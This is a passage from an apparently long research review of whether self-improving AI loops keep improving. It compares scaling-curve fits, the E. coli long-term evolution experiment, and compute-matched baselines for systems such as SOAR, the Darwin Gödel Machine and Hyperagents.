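B_lin is the gain in score each time ln C rises by 1, and C_ref is the compute at which the fitted line crosses R0, the original model's score. The log-sigmoid law is the one Khatri and colleagues used, with R0 fixed at its measured value and the asymptote A limited to 100%.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws separately to the scores on each of five tests: MATH500 and two years of AIME for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for coding, and ACPBench for planning. The table gives the fitted coefficients, with compute measured in hundreds of GPU-hours. The last column gives the asymptote they got from the same scores when they measured compute in training steps.

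| Training data | Test | A (%) | B | C_mid | B_lin (points) | C_ref | A from steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH500 | 100.0 | 0.54 | 41.7 | 2.76 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 36.1 | 1.23 | 8.1 | 5.66 | 1.2 | 37.9 |
| Maths | AIME 2025 | 26.2 | 1.71 | 9.1 | 3.83 | 1.8 | 25.9 |
| Maths | LiveCodeBench | 100.0 | 0.39 | over 10,000 | 1.28 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| Maths | ACPBench | 69.3 | 1.69 | 15.8 | 4.56 | 2.9 | 72.3 |
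| Maths and code | MATH500 | 90.4 | 1.00 | 5.9 | 3.05 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| Maths and code | AIME 2024 | 46.6 | 1.56 | 8.3 | 9.52 | 1.6 | 45.8 |
| Maths and code | AIME 2025 | 35.8 | 0.96 | 11.2 | 4.72 | 1.1 | 36.2 |
| Maths and code | LiveCodeBench | 48.5 | 0.59 | 89.3 | 1.94 | 1.0 | 38.0 |
| Maths and code | ACPBench | 76.2 | 1.19 | 11.7 | 5.59 | 1.6 | 74.0 |

Up to step 200, the two laws are often nearly indistinguishable. In the GPU-hour fits, their R² values differ by at most 0.04 on the same test. The log-linear law has the higher R² in three of the ten cases, even though it has one fewer constant.

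Some of the asymptotes are clearly not estimates of a real ceiling. In two cases A reached the highest value the researchers allowed, so the fit gave no ceiling below 100%. On LiveCodeBench, the run with coding problems has an asymptote of 48.5% when the scores are fitted against GPU-hours and 38.0% when they are fitted against steps. A real ceiling doesn't depend on the axis, so a difference of 10 points shows how little these scores constrain it. On AIME 2024, the asymptote from steps is 45.8%, slightly below the 46.2% the model had already scored at step 200.

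After step 200, the maths-only run followed the log-linear law more closely than the log-sigmoid law. The run that included coding problems saturated. The log-sigmoid law tracked its later scores better on MATH500, AIME, ACPBench and the average of the tests, while the log-linear law predicted too much growth.

One of these two outcomes is more informative than the other. The next table gives each law's predicted scores for step 350, calculated from the step-based coefficients.

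| Training data | Test | Score at step 200 | Log-linear forecast | Log-sigmoid forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH500 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 38.2 | 36.0 |
| Maths | AIME 2025 | 25.2 | 28.7 | 25.8 |
| Maths | LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Maths | ACPBench | 66.1 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Maths and code | MATH500 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| Maths and code | AIME 2024 | 46.2 | 54.9 | 45.5 |
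| Maths and code | AIME 2025 | 31.4 | 35.9 | 33.9 |
| Maths and code | LiveCodeBench | 36.7 | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| Maths and code | ACPBench | 72.1 | 78.6 | 73.7 |

For the run with coding problems, the log-linear forecasts are on average 3.8 points higher than those from the curve with a ceiling, and the gap on AIME 2024 is more than 9 points, so the later scores could distinguish between the two laws. For the maths run, the average gap is only 0.3 points, and the curve with a ceiling gives the higher forecast on three of the five tests. The gap on AIME 2024 is 2.2 points, but the sampling error with 32 answers to each of 30 questions can be as large as 1.6 points. The maths run is weak evidence for unbounded growth because the two laws give nearly the same forecasts.

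Cheng and colleagues describe only one run for each set of problems, so it's unclear whether the coding problems caused the saturation. Their forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics, and scores on individual tests moved more erratically than the average score. Khatri and colleagues had an easier task, because they forecast performance on held-out questions of the same kind as the training questions.

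### Why both laws fit the same data

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the close match. In their simplified model, a language model first picks a strategy for a problem, such as algebraic simplification or a search through all cases, and then carries it out. They assume that after some point in training, the language model's skill at carrying out valid strategies stops changing. From then on, the score depends only on u, the probability of picking a valid strategy.

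In this model, u grows at a rate proportional to u²(1 − u)². Growth is slow while valid strategies are rare, fastest when u is one half, and slow again as u approaches 1, so the curve is S-shaped. Late in training, each doubling of compute roughly halves the remaining distance to the ceiling.

The researchers then prove that when u rises over a narrow range, from a to b, each of the two laws matches this curve with an error at most proportional to (b − a)². Halving the range therefore cuts the maximum error to about a quarter, so both laws will fit a short enough stretch of training.

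According to the main text, these error limits stay below 1% for ranges up to 30 percentage points wide. But in an appendix example where u rises from 0.65 to 0.95, the limit is about 4.9% for the log-sigmoid law and 1.75% for the log-linear law. The actual errors may be smaller than these limits. The proof also assumes a single training problem, so it explains why the laws can look alike but not how long they will do so in a real run.

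The growth in this theory always has a ceiling, because a probability can't exceed 1, but the log-linear law, which has no ceiling, can accurately describe part of that growth. A log-linear forecast can therefore succeed over one doubling of compute even if growth levels off later. Cheng and colleagues also caution that their asymptotes "do not establish long-run performance ceilings" and that longer forecasts need separate tests.

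### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

The longest test of a bounded curve against an unbounded one comes from biology. In the long-term evolution experiment, twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* have been evolving separately in the same simple environment since the late 1980s. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows back over about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can directly compare bacteria from different times.

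The score is relative fitness, which is the growth rate of an evolved population divided by that of a reference strain grown in the same flask. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (2019), a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected the populations to reach their maximum fitness within a few thousand generations.

In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Richard Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of measurements. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the equations, in which w is the average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

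Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

Power law: w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095

The hyperbola can never exceed 1.7007. This power law, unlike the one with a ceiling in the ScaleRL comparison, has no limit, but late in the experiment each doubling of the number of generations raises fitness by only about 7%. Even millions of generations ahead, it implies growth rates that some bacteria can reach under ideal conditions. Both curves have two constants, so neither can fit better just by having more of them.

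The hyperbola and the power law both fitted the full series well, though the power law fitted better. The 2013 study then fitted each curve to only part of the data, such as the first 20,000 generations, to test how well it predicted the rest. The hyperbola consistently predicted too little later growth, while the power law predicted it accurately.

The 2015 study extended the test to 60,000 generations. The expected differences were now small, so the researchers ran more than 1,100 new competitions, about 40 for each population at each of three time points. They could use only nine of the twelve populations, because the others either no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably or had evolved to feed on citrate in the medium, which made the standard competition unsuitable.

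| Generations | Measured gain in fitness | Power law | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The gain in average fitness over the whole period was about four times what the hyperbola predicted. Even if average fitness had started at the hyperbola's value for 40,000 generations, this gain would have taken it past the hyperbola's ceiling. The power law came much closer but also predicted too little growth. Its prediction of 3.9% falls just below the 95% interval for the gain, which is about 4.0% to 6.2% based on the variation among the nine populations.

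Only the second row is strictly a forecast, because the 2013 fits already included data up to generation 50,000. The measured gain in that row is compatible with the power law (p = 0.08) but not with the hyperbola (p = 0.002).

The result depended on having several populations. Between generations 50,000 and 60,000, one population gained 5.2% and another gained only 0.2%, which is closer to the hyperbola's forecast than to the power law's. A researcher with a single population could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one it was. Most self-improvement studies that extend a run extend only one run.

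Lenski and colleagues conclude that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time". The evidence for "a long time" is much better than the evidence for "indefinitely". The hyperbola can be rewritten as 1.7007 − 3105/(t + 4431), which is a power law with a ceiling and an exponent of 1. The experiment ruled out this curve, but a bounded curve with a smaller exponent would approach its ceiling far more slowly, and neither comparison included one.

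### Whether the fitness score measures improvement

Relative fitness, like an Elo rating, measures success in competition, and it can rise while other measures fall. *The stagnation paradox* (2021) points out that a strain with higher fitness doesn't necessarily grow faster when it is alone in a flask. The evolved populations produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each is grown separately under the standard conditions.

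How researchers calculate fitness can also affect the shape of the curve. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compares two common definitions. Fitness per generation is the evolved strain's growth divided by the ancestor's, where growth is the logarithm of the factor by which a strain multiplies. Fitness per cycle is the evolved strain's growth over a day minus the ancestor's.

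They describe a hypothetical population whose growth rate improves until it reaches a maximum, while the number of cells it produces from the same food keeps falling. Fitness per cycle levels off early, but fitness per generation continues to rise. This is because the evolved strain uses up more of the food, so the ancestor grows less in each competition, and dividing by this smaller number raises the ratio. The same bacteria would therefore seem to have saturated under the first definition and to be still improving under the second.

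This did not happen in the real experiment. Fink and Manhart reanalysed the 2013 data and found the same long-term trend under both definitions. But the two definitions gave different rankings of the populations at almost every time point, and which population was the fittest depended on the definition used. The evidence for continued growth is therefore less sensitive to the choice of definition than comparisons between populations are. A similar check for a self-improvement run would be to repeat the extrapolation test with a second reasonable score.

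### Fitting practices for self-improvement runs

A useful test needs to include a credible competing curve. Khatri and colleagues compared two curves that both have ceilings, while the bacterial studies compared a bounded curve that approaches its limit quickly with an unbounded one. A self-improvement study should compare at least a logarithmic curve, a bounded exponential and a power law with a ceiling. It should also include a flat line at the last score before the cutoff, since a flattening run may have stopped improving altogether.

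Researchers should calculate the gap between the rival forecasts before running more rounds. If the gap is smaller than the noise at the planned end of the run, as it probably was for the maths run, even a perfect match to one curve will be weak evidence against the other. How far a forecast extrapolates is usually best measured by the ratio of the final compute to the compute at the cutoff. Going from round 3 to round 6 doubles the number of rounds, while going from round 50 to round 60 adds only a fifth, although it takes more work.

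Researchers must also not use the held-back rounds to make any other decision. If they try several formulas or starting points and keep the one that best predicts those rounds, the rounds have become part of the fit, and the new forecast must be tested on later ones. Repeating the test with several cutoffs, as the 2013 study did with its truncated data, shows whether a curve forecasts well in general or succeeded once by luck.

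The same applies to the fitting window. A study can have good reason to leave out early scores, for example if the model mainly learned an answer format in the first round. But the reason should come from what happened in the run, not from how well the curve fits without those scores, and the study should report the asymptote with and without them. When the estimate varies as much as it did for the power law in the ScaleRL run, reporting the range is more honest than reporting any single value.

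The estimated ceiling should also have an interval. One way to calculate it is to fix the ceiling at a series of values, refit the other constants each time, and keep every value that fits almost as well as the best one. For the bounded exponential fitted to all seven SCOPE scores, the usual 95% threshold gives an interval of about 45.0 to 47.4, with a best estimate of 45.9. The last measured score was 44.8.

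This interval is too narrow because it depends on the assumptions that errors are independent and that the bounded exponential is the right formula. If we also allow for the power law with a ceiling of about 80, the interval has no useful upper limit. Fitting each of several repeated runs separately, as Khatri and colleagues did, avoids the assumption about errors, but we can tell which formula is right only from later scores for which the formulas give different predictions.

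## Comparison with the same compute spent without the loop

Even an accurate forecast that a run will keep improving does not show why it improves. Each extra round of a loop adds attempts at the problems, calls to the checker and often training, all of which can raise a score without any self-improvement. To isolate the loop's own contribution, researchers need a compute-matched baseline, which is a system that gets the same compute but leaves out the self-improvement step.

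### Repeated sampling from an unchanged model

Because a language model's answers vary, it may fail at a problem once and solve it on a later attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this formula to 100 invented problems, in five groups of 20. Each entry is the percentage of problems that the model solves at least once.

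| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 65.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63.2 | 100.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63.2 |
| All problems | 12.2 | 35.1 | 54.8 | 74.5 | 92.6 |

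The model learns nothing here, so its success rate on a single attempt stays at 12.2%. But the share of problems it has solved rises by about 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in attempts, or 6 points per doubling. This growth is close to the log-linear law and continues until the model has solved every problem.

Suppose a loop made 100 attempts per problem in each round and reported the share solved so far. Its first six scores would be 54.8, 61.3, 64.8, 67.0, 68.7 and 70.1. These look much like the scores from a published self-improvement run, with gains that shrink but don't stop.

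Real models behave in a similar way. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of repeated sampling, found that an exponentiated power law often describes the share of problems solved:

share solved = exp(−a·k^(−b))

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this pattern as a power-law fall in the negative logarithm of the average success rate. Some combinations of model and test clearly depart from this pattern.

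A cumulative solve rate therefore needs a sampling baseline before its growth can count as evidence of learning. The single-attempt score avoids this problem because repeated sampling doesn't change it, but it can rise without the model learning to solve any new problems. If training raised the easiest group in the table from 50% to 100%, the single-attempt score would gain 10 points, although the model could already solve all of those problems within a few attempts. Reporting both scores would distinguish this kind of improvement from solving new problems.

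### Five baselines and what they isolate

Researchers can remove different parts of a loop, and each removal answers a different question.

| Baseline | What it does | What a lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | An unchanged model makes independent attempts | The value of using earlier results at all |
| Search without learning | An unchanged model revises its earlier attempts using feedback | The value of training on those attempts |
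| Ordinary training on fixed data | The model trains on the original tasks only | The value of the tasks the loop generates |
| Frozen task-writer | The solver trains, but the model that writes its tasks does not | The value of adapting the tasks to the solver |
| Frozen self-modifier | The original agent writes every change to later agents | The value of improvements in the ability to make changes |

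A loop can beat the weaker baselines even if its self-improvement step contributes nothing. For example, a coding agent that revises its programs after seeing error messages may beat parallel sampling because the messages are useful. Only a comparison with search without learning would show whether training on the results adds anything.

Two of the loops described earlier had baselines from the middle of this table. Bailey and colleagues compared SGS with ordinary reinforcement learning and with an untrained Conjecturer, and Kwan and colleagues froze SCOPE's task-writer after round 1.

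### What has to be equal

"The same compute" can refer to several quantities. A fair comparison should consider at least the tokens generated, checker calls, training steps, tuning effort, and the evaluations used to choose the final system. Matching one of these often leaves another unequal.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran into several of these conflicts in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, a checker scores them, and the better ones guide later rewrites. The researchers gave $20 per problem to ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code-evolution system, and the same amount to each of two simple baselines. ShinkaEvolve took about 10 hours per problem, but the baselines took 1 to 3 because they could run many programs in parallel. ShinkaEvolve also split its budget between one strong model and two cheaper ones,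 while the baselines used only the strong model.

Written hints can matter as much as compute. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for a circle-packing problem contains expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. With that prompt, it found the best result previously reported for ShinkaEvolve in all three runs, compared with one run out of three with a minimal prompt. Giving such hints to only one system in a comparison would make its search method look better than it is, because some of the gain would come from human knowledge.

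Tuning creates a similar imbalance. ShinkaEvolve has tens of adjustable settings and parallel sampling has almost none, so a researcher can spend weeks tuning ShinkaEvolve and no time on parallel sampling. Gideoni and colleagues tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings to avoid treating it unfairly. Researchers probably more often under-tune the simpler baseline, since they usually know their own system best.

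Evaluations used for selection are easy to overlook because they don't train anything. In agent design, they can be the main expense, since testing one candidate typically costs $1 to $10, far more than writing it. Testing more candidates also inflates the best-so-far score.

No single unit of compute is enough for this comparison. A sensible approach is to match the two systems on the resource that limits practical use, report their use of the other resources, and repeat the comparison with the systems matched on whichever of those others differs most between them.

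### The gap between loop and baseline

A loop's lead over the no-loop baseline at one level of compute is weak evidence about whether the loop will keep improving. It is more useful to measure how the gap changes as both systems get more compute.

If the gap between the loop and the baseline widens, the loop is making gains that the baseline can't get from the same compute. If the gap stays constant, the loop had a one-off advantage, and its later growth is no faster than the baseline's. If the gap closes, the loop improves sooner but may not reach a higher final score. A widening gap doesn't show that growth will continue indefinitely, because the loop may be approaching a higher ceiling than the baseline's. A constant gap is a strong reason to doubt that the loop's slow late growth comes from self-improvement.

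We can also express the gap as a compute multiplier, the factor by which the baseline's compute must grow to reach the loop's score. Suppose a system solves problems like those in the first table but needs only a quarter of the attempts. It leads the unchanged model by about 12 points at 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. At 10,000 attempts it is still four times as efficient, but its lead falls to 7 points because both systems are close to 100%. The multiplier is therefore the better measure near a maximum score.

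Changes in the gap are hard to measure precisely because they depend on four scores, two for each system. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the change has a standard error of 4 points. Using the same questions for both systems would reduce this error.

In the SCOPE control experiment, the gap grew to 2.6 points within two rounds of freezing the task-writer. But the frozen version used less compute because the task-writer no longer trained, so the comparison matched rounds but not total training.

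### SOAR and search without learning

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, compared a loop directly with search by an unchanged model. Their system, SOAR, works on ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. A few examples illustrate a hidden rule, and the model has to write a Python program that applies the rule to a new grid. In each round:

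1. The model writes up to 3,000 programs for each puzzle.
2. It makes up to 3,000 revisions, using the outputs of earlier programs as feedback.
3. A weighted vote among the programs' outputs selects two final answers.
4. The researchers select up to 50 programs and 50 successful revisions per puzzle as training data.
5. They train the original model on these data, and the trained model starts the next round.

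Failed programs can also provide training data, because a program that gives the wrong output for its own puzzle correctly solves a different puzzle, one whose answers are the outputs it produced.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, search without learning stopped improving much after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. One round of learning improved performance, and later rounds improved it further. To check that the first improvement didn't come only from extra compute, Pourcel and colleagues gave the original model 12,600 attempts, equal to the 6,000 before training and 6,000 after it, plus 5% for the training itself. The trained model still did far better.

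This is good evidence that learning added something, but the comparison was not fully matched. The researchers plotted it on the 400 training puzzles, whose correct answers they had used to select the training data. The unchanged model had the same compute but not this information. The researchers say the advantage also holds on the 400 test puzzles, where SOAR had no access to the answers.

The flattening at 5,200 attempts is also not very surprising, because SOAR's score depends on choosing the right answer by vote and can level off while the model continues to find new solutions. On average across the models, voting solved 9.5 percentage points fewer puzzles than a perfect selector would have. Slow growth is also still possible, since 12,600 attempts is only 1.3 doublings beyond 5,200.

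The compute match covers only the first round. A baseline for four rounds of learning would need about 31,000 attempts per puzzle by the same arithmetic. SOAR's highest scores are even further from a matched comparison, because they come from models trained on data from all five models in the study. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved at each stage.

| Model | Search without learning | Trained on its own data | Trained on data from all models and rounds | After two more rounds on the test puzzles |
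|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

On average, training on a model's own data added 4.9 points. Switching to the shared data added another 11.5, and the final rounds, in which the models trained on the test puzzles without seeing the answers, added 4.1. More than half of the improvement therefore came with the switch to shared data, which no single model had produced.

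For the smallest model, this is closer to learning from stronger models than to self-improvement. If the attempts are equally long and compute grows in proportion to model size, one round of search by all five models also uses about 35 times as much compute as a round by the smallest alone.

SOAR's results support the conclusion that learning raised the level that search alone had reached, but they don't show that the gap would keep widening. Pourcel and colleagues report that the gains diminished over later rounds and describe "clear performance slow downs rather than unbounded improvement".

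### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SOAR changes the weights of a language model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged and let a coding agent rewrite the software around it, including its tools and workflow. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests changes on coding tasks, whereas the theoretical Gödel machine it is named after would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

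In each iteration, the system picks an agent at random from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few successful descendants. A separate language model reads the agent's test logs and suggests one improvement, which the agent implements by editing its own code. The system then tests the new agent on 10 tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive and tests it on 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the system tests the strongest agents on 200 tasks in total.

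After 80 iterations, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, it had risen from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one component changed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
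| Frozen self-modifier | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The most relevant baseline is the run with a frozen self-modifier. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full loop, so most of the improvement didn't require agents that were better at modifying agents. The other 11 points may come from that ability. The frozen version improved early and then slowed sharply, so the gap widened during the run.

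On 200 tasks, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for the difference between two agents, so an 11-point gap is about three standard errors. But this leaves out the variation between runs, which Zhang and colleagues measured only on Polyglot. Three full runs there had an average score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The frozen version scored well below that, at 28.0%, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gap on Polyglot. We still don't know how much SWE-bench runs vary.

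The full DGM and the frozen version ran for the same number of iterations, but the full version had more agents to evaluate and choose from. On SWE-bench, 41 of its new agents (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 (32.5%) for the frozen version. If all the agents were equally good, taking the best score from 41 instead of 26 would add only about 1 point by luck on a 60-task test, so most of the 11-point gap must have another source.

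A larger uncertainty concerns the compute each agent uses per task. One of the DGM's discoveries was to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. This is a form of repeated sampling, so the final agent uses more compute per task than the original. Giving the original agent the same number of attempts and the same selector would show how much of the 30-point gain came from better tools.

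The Polyglot score also fell from 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the improvement was real, but selection had made it look larger.

### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems have changed how they select agents and what an agent may modify. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its descendants' success as well as its own score. This is a reasonable response to a weakness in the DGM, where a high-scoring agent may not produce good successors.

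Some of the reported scores are much higher than the DGM's. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% for two newer systems on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. These scores don't show that self-improvement has become more effective, because the systems use different language models and the DGM was tested on a different set of tasks. A score near 57% on 60 tasks also has a standard error of 6.4 points.

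*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes more of the DGM editable. In the original system, fixed, human-written instructions determine how to look for improvements, but a hyperagent can rewrite those instructions too. The researchers ran every method five times, which makes their comparisons considerably stronger than those in the original study.

On the 50-task subset of Polyglot, 80 iterations raised the median score from 14% to 34%, about the same as the original DGM. The researchers also ran 100 iterations in which agents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on test tasks kept out of the search, with 95% intervals in brackets.

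| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Frozen self-modifier | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The lead over the frozen self-modifier is statistically significant on both tasks, but it is inflated on paper review. The original agent scored zero there because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and the frozen version usually failed to fix this within 100 iterations. Much of the 0.710 may therefore come from fixing the format. The robot task gives a better comparison because the frozen version made real progress there and still fell behind. The lead over the hand-customised DGM was not statistically significant on either task.

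### Program evolution against simple sampling

Neither DGM study reports a comparison with plain sampling using equal compute. Gideoni and colleagues made this comparison for related systems in which the language model stays fixed and the programs change. For their first baseline, they sampled many independent programs from the model and kept the best. For the second, sequential sampling, they showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring high-scoring ones.

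On nine mathematical problems, with $20 spent per method on each problem, sequential sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, and parallel sampling did somewhat worse. All three methods reached the same value on two problems, probably because they had hit the same ceiling. On the other seven, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while parallel sampling won on two and lost on five.

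The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so a few of these results might change with repeats. They also estimated how often each baseline would match ShinkaEvolve at smaller budgets. Both baselines compared well at every budget up to $20, with no sign that the more complex ShinkaEvolve gained an advantage as spending increased.

Three other tests used different limits:

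| Task | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics for 10 optimization problems | 50 programs per problem | Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | Parallel sampling beat AIDE, a specialised system, on 2, and sequential sampling on 6 |
| Agents for AIME maths questions | 50 tested agents for parallel sampling, about 60 for ShinkaEvolve | No clear difference after repeated evaluation |

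In the competitions, parallel sampling did poorly, but sequential sampling, which can build on earlier programs, did about as well as AIDE. This shows that feedback can matter, but it doesn't support using a loop more elaborate than sequential sampling.

In the AIME test, the search methods had to design an agent that makes a series of calls to a small language model. All of them selected agents that were more than 10 points less accurate on the test questions than on the validation questions. A majority vote over several answers from the same small model did better than any of the originally selected agents. Gideoni and colleagues re-evaluated the agents ten times and estimated a 0.49 probability that a run of ShinkaEvolve's agent would beat a run of parallel sampling's agent.

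Changing the problem helped more than changing the search method. For one inequality, all three methods reached a bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The plateau at 0.3521 came from how the problem was originally set up, so a longer run of any of these methods would probably not have lowered the bound.

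These results show that a complicated search can produce a rising curve and still gain no more than simple sampling. They don't come from direct tests on loops that train a model or on systems like the DGM that modify themselves.

### Gains that carry over to later tasks

Comparisons at equal compute can also be unfair to a loop. Thousands of attempts at one problem leave nothing behind for the next problem, whereas a better model or agent can be used again. If developing the improved system costs F, and solving a new task then costs c1 instead of c0, the loop has paid for itself after

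m = F/(c0 − c1)

tasks. A loop could lose a comparison on a single task and still be worthwhile over a hundred. To test this argument, researchers have to take the improved system to new tasks and measure how much compute it saves there.

SOAR passes a modest version of this test. Training a model on its own data from the training puzzles improved its results on new puzzles by an average of 4.9 points, with the same limit on attempts per puzzle.

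The DGM's improvements transferred to some settings but not others. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, although it had never been tested on Polyglot during the search. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the language model of the best Polyglot agent, the gain was only about 1 point with either of two Claude models.

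The large SWE-bench gain partly reflects a weak starting point. The original agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file, and it did no better with the newer language model than with the older one. Better editing tools could help almost any model in that situation. On Polyglot, the same two Claude models already scored above 30% with the original agent.

*Hyperagents* contains the most direct test. The researchers gave agents developed on paper review and robot rewards a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They froze the part of each agent that makes modifications, then allowed 50 iterations. The median score reached 0.630 starting from the transferred agents but stayed at 0.0 starting from the original ones. Transferring only the part that makes modifications gave 0.620, so the reusable gain was mainly an ability to improve other agents.

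In a longer experiment, both groups could continue to modify themselves for 200 iterations. The transferred agents reached 0.640 and the original ones 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first experiment was shorter and also had self-modification switched off, so the two are not directly comparable. But together they suggest that the earlier learning gave the transferred agents a head start, and that a fresh loop could close most of the gap with enough compute.

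The head start may still save compute overall. The transferred agents came from runs of 100 iterations and needed about 50 more to reach 0.63. If a fresh loop needed 100 iterations to reach that score, the savings would make up for the earlier run after two new tasks. If it needed only 60, making up for the earlier run would take ten tasks. The median scores at 50 and 200 iterations don't show which figure is closer, so a study of reusable gains should report how many iterations each group needs to reach the same score.

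## Theories that predict a ceiling

A flattening score would be easier to interpret if we knew why the loop improves. Several theories describe a mechanism that must eventually stop producing gains, which would imply a ceiling even when a run is too short to show one. But each theory assumes that some part of the loop, such as the judge or the reference data, is fixed, and its ceiling applies only while that part doesn't change.

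### The generation–verification gap

In many loops, the model checks its own work. It writes several answers to each question, judges them, and trains on the ones it rates as correct. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, worked out how much one such round can add. They write J(f) for the average score of a model f, and define the generation–verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

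where "f filtered by g" means the answers that remain after a judge g has removed those it rates as wrong. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If the newly trained model matches the score of the filtered answers to within an error ε, then

J(new model) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε

The same assumption also limits the gain to the gap plus ε. A model that can no longer pick out its better answers can therefore gain almost nothing more from this procedure.

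In an invented example, a model answers every question correctly half the time. On 80% of the questions, it accepts correct answers twice as often as wrong ones. On the other 20%, where the wrong answers are plausible, it accepts wrong answers twice as often as correct ones. If its judgement never changes and it learns the accepted answers perfectly, each round doubles the odds of a correct answer on the first group and halves them on the second. Its average accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, 68%, 73% and 76% over four rounds, and approaches a ceiling of 80%, the share of questions on which it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

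On the remaining questions, correct answers gradually disappear. Song and colleagues found signs of this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model. Over several rounds, it became more likely to solve a question within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many.

When the loop was run on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. In the two smallest models, accuracy rose by more than the gap in the first round because training had also taught them the required answer format. Researchers can distinguish that kind of gain from self-improvement by measuring the gap, but not from a series of scores alone.

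A gap close to zero does not prove a ceiling, since late gains are also tiny under logarithmic growth. Song and colleagues also argue that indefinite improvement is unrealistic because no new information enters the loop. The argument is reasonable for a model that only judges itself, but it does not apply to loops with an outside checker.

The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it stayed below 1 point for all four Qwen-2 models tested, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that can't answer a factual question usually can't check an answer to it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9% but had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller models had almost no gap.

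### The solver–verifier model

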